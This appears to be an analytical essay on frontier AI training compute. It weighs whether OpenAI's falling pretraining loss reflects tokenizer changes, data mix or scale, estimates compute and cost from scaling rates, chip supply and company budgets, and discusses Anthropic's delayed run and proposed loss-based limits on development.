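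Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. It may also not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. If the newer models need 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and a loss of 0.90 per token is equivalent to about 0.86 under the old division. That difference is roughly two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, so the early part of the curve could look too flat.

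The same change can't explain the steep part, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again in 2026. A different mix of training data might explain it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that can still improve pretraining. Since the test consists of code, training on more code would lower this loss further than the model's general ability would justify.

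Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and Anthropic's figures give some reason to agree. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 showed a sharp drop in loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable released model, on a general index of ability. One model isn't much evidence, but a quirk of OpenAI's codebase wouldn't affect an Anthropic model. Delayed scaling and better methods together seem the most likely explanation, though the published data can't separate their effects.

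### What loss can reveal about compute

Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss can also show a lack of progress. If OpenAI's methods improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but its models' pretraining loss barely changed, the company can't have increased pretraining compute much for the models in between, other than GPT-4.5, and may even have reduced it.

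Loss does not measure total training compute, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A rough conversion shows that the missing axis matters a great deal. METR's steeper line falls by about 0.12 over nine months, a 13% reduction from a starting loss of 0.90, which is about that of GPT-4o. The next table shows how much more compute that reduction would take if methods did not improve, starting from a base model trained with as much compute as GPT-4.

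| Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute | Increase needed | Resulting run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | about 80x | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 11% | about 16x | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 15% | about 7x | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The middle row uses the rate that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. They measured it on ordinary web text with much smaller models, so the rate for OpenAI's code could easily be different. At that rate, OpenAI could have produced the whole improvement with a run smaller than Grok 4's, and any gain from better methods would further reduce the compute needed. At the lowest rate, it would have needed more than three times Grok 4's compute. The improvement in loss is therefore compatible with a new record for training compute but doesn't require one.

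Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which could double a model's total training compute without changing that loss.

### Chip supply and spending

The global supply of new AI chips is growing more slowly than frontier training compute did. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown but considers them statistically insignificant. They may reflect a lull before Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, of which the company had recorded no sales by July 2026.

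If the largest run grows 5x per year and chip supply grows 2.5x, the run's share of the world's new chips must double every year. A few companies can sustain this for a while, but not indefinitely. The table shows what runs on the two trend lines would require, assuming 100 days of training, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour.

| Run | FLOP | H100 equivalents | Cost |
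|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's total | 5 × 10^26 | about 150,000 | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion |
| 4x line, December 2026 | 3.6 × 10^27 | about 1.1 million | $3.8 billion to $7.6 billion |
| 5x line, December 2026 | 8.4 × 10^27 | about 2.5 million | $9 billion to $18 billion |

A run on the 4x line would fit inside Colossus 2, the largest data centre, which has 1.5 million H100 equivalents. A run on the 5x line would require the developer to use 8-bit numbers or a second site. For the model to appear by December 2026, either run would have had to start months ago, when less hardware was available. The 5x line is therefore doubtful for 2026, and the 4x line was within reach for at most a few companies.

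Money is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At the prices above, a run on the 4x line would use 8–15% of that, and a run on the 5x line would use 18–35%. Newer chips would lower both shares. In 2024, all of OpenAI's final runs used less than 10% of a budget that covered only R&D, so a run on the 5x line would be a much larger commitment than any the company has made before.

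According to You, Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about 4x per year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. Hutcheson (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. With spending growing this quickly, Anthropic has enough compute for larger runs, but it still trains most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP because it has found better uses for its compute.

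### Runs that developers choose to delay

Developers may also hold back large runs for safety reasons. Nesov writes that Anthropic has delayed a pretraining run to January 2027, and links to a post by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on voluntary steps to slow frontier development. Nesov doesn't give the original start date, and the figure for the run's size, about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, is another guess. A model of that size released in July 2027 would have three times Grok 4's compute. The record would then have grown only 1.7x per year since Grok 4, and the model would have about a fifth of the compute on the 4x line.

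Broader limits could affect pretraining more than other kinds of training. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Lorica (2026) summarises two of them in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Anthropic also expects to divide its compute differently if developers coordinate on a slower pace.

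Ivanov calculates that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the results for open-weight models apply to closed ones. Under such a limit, pretraining compute could level off while developers' total compute kept growing.
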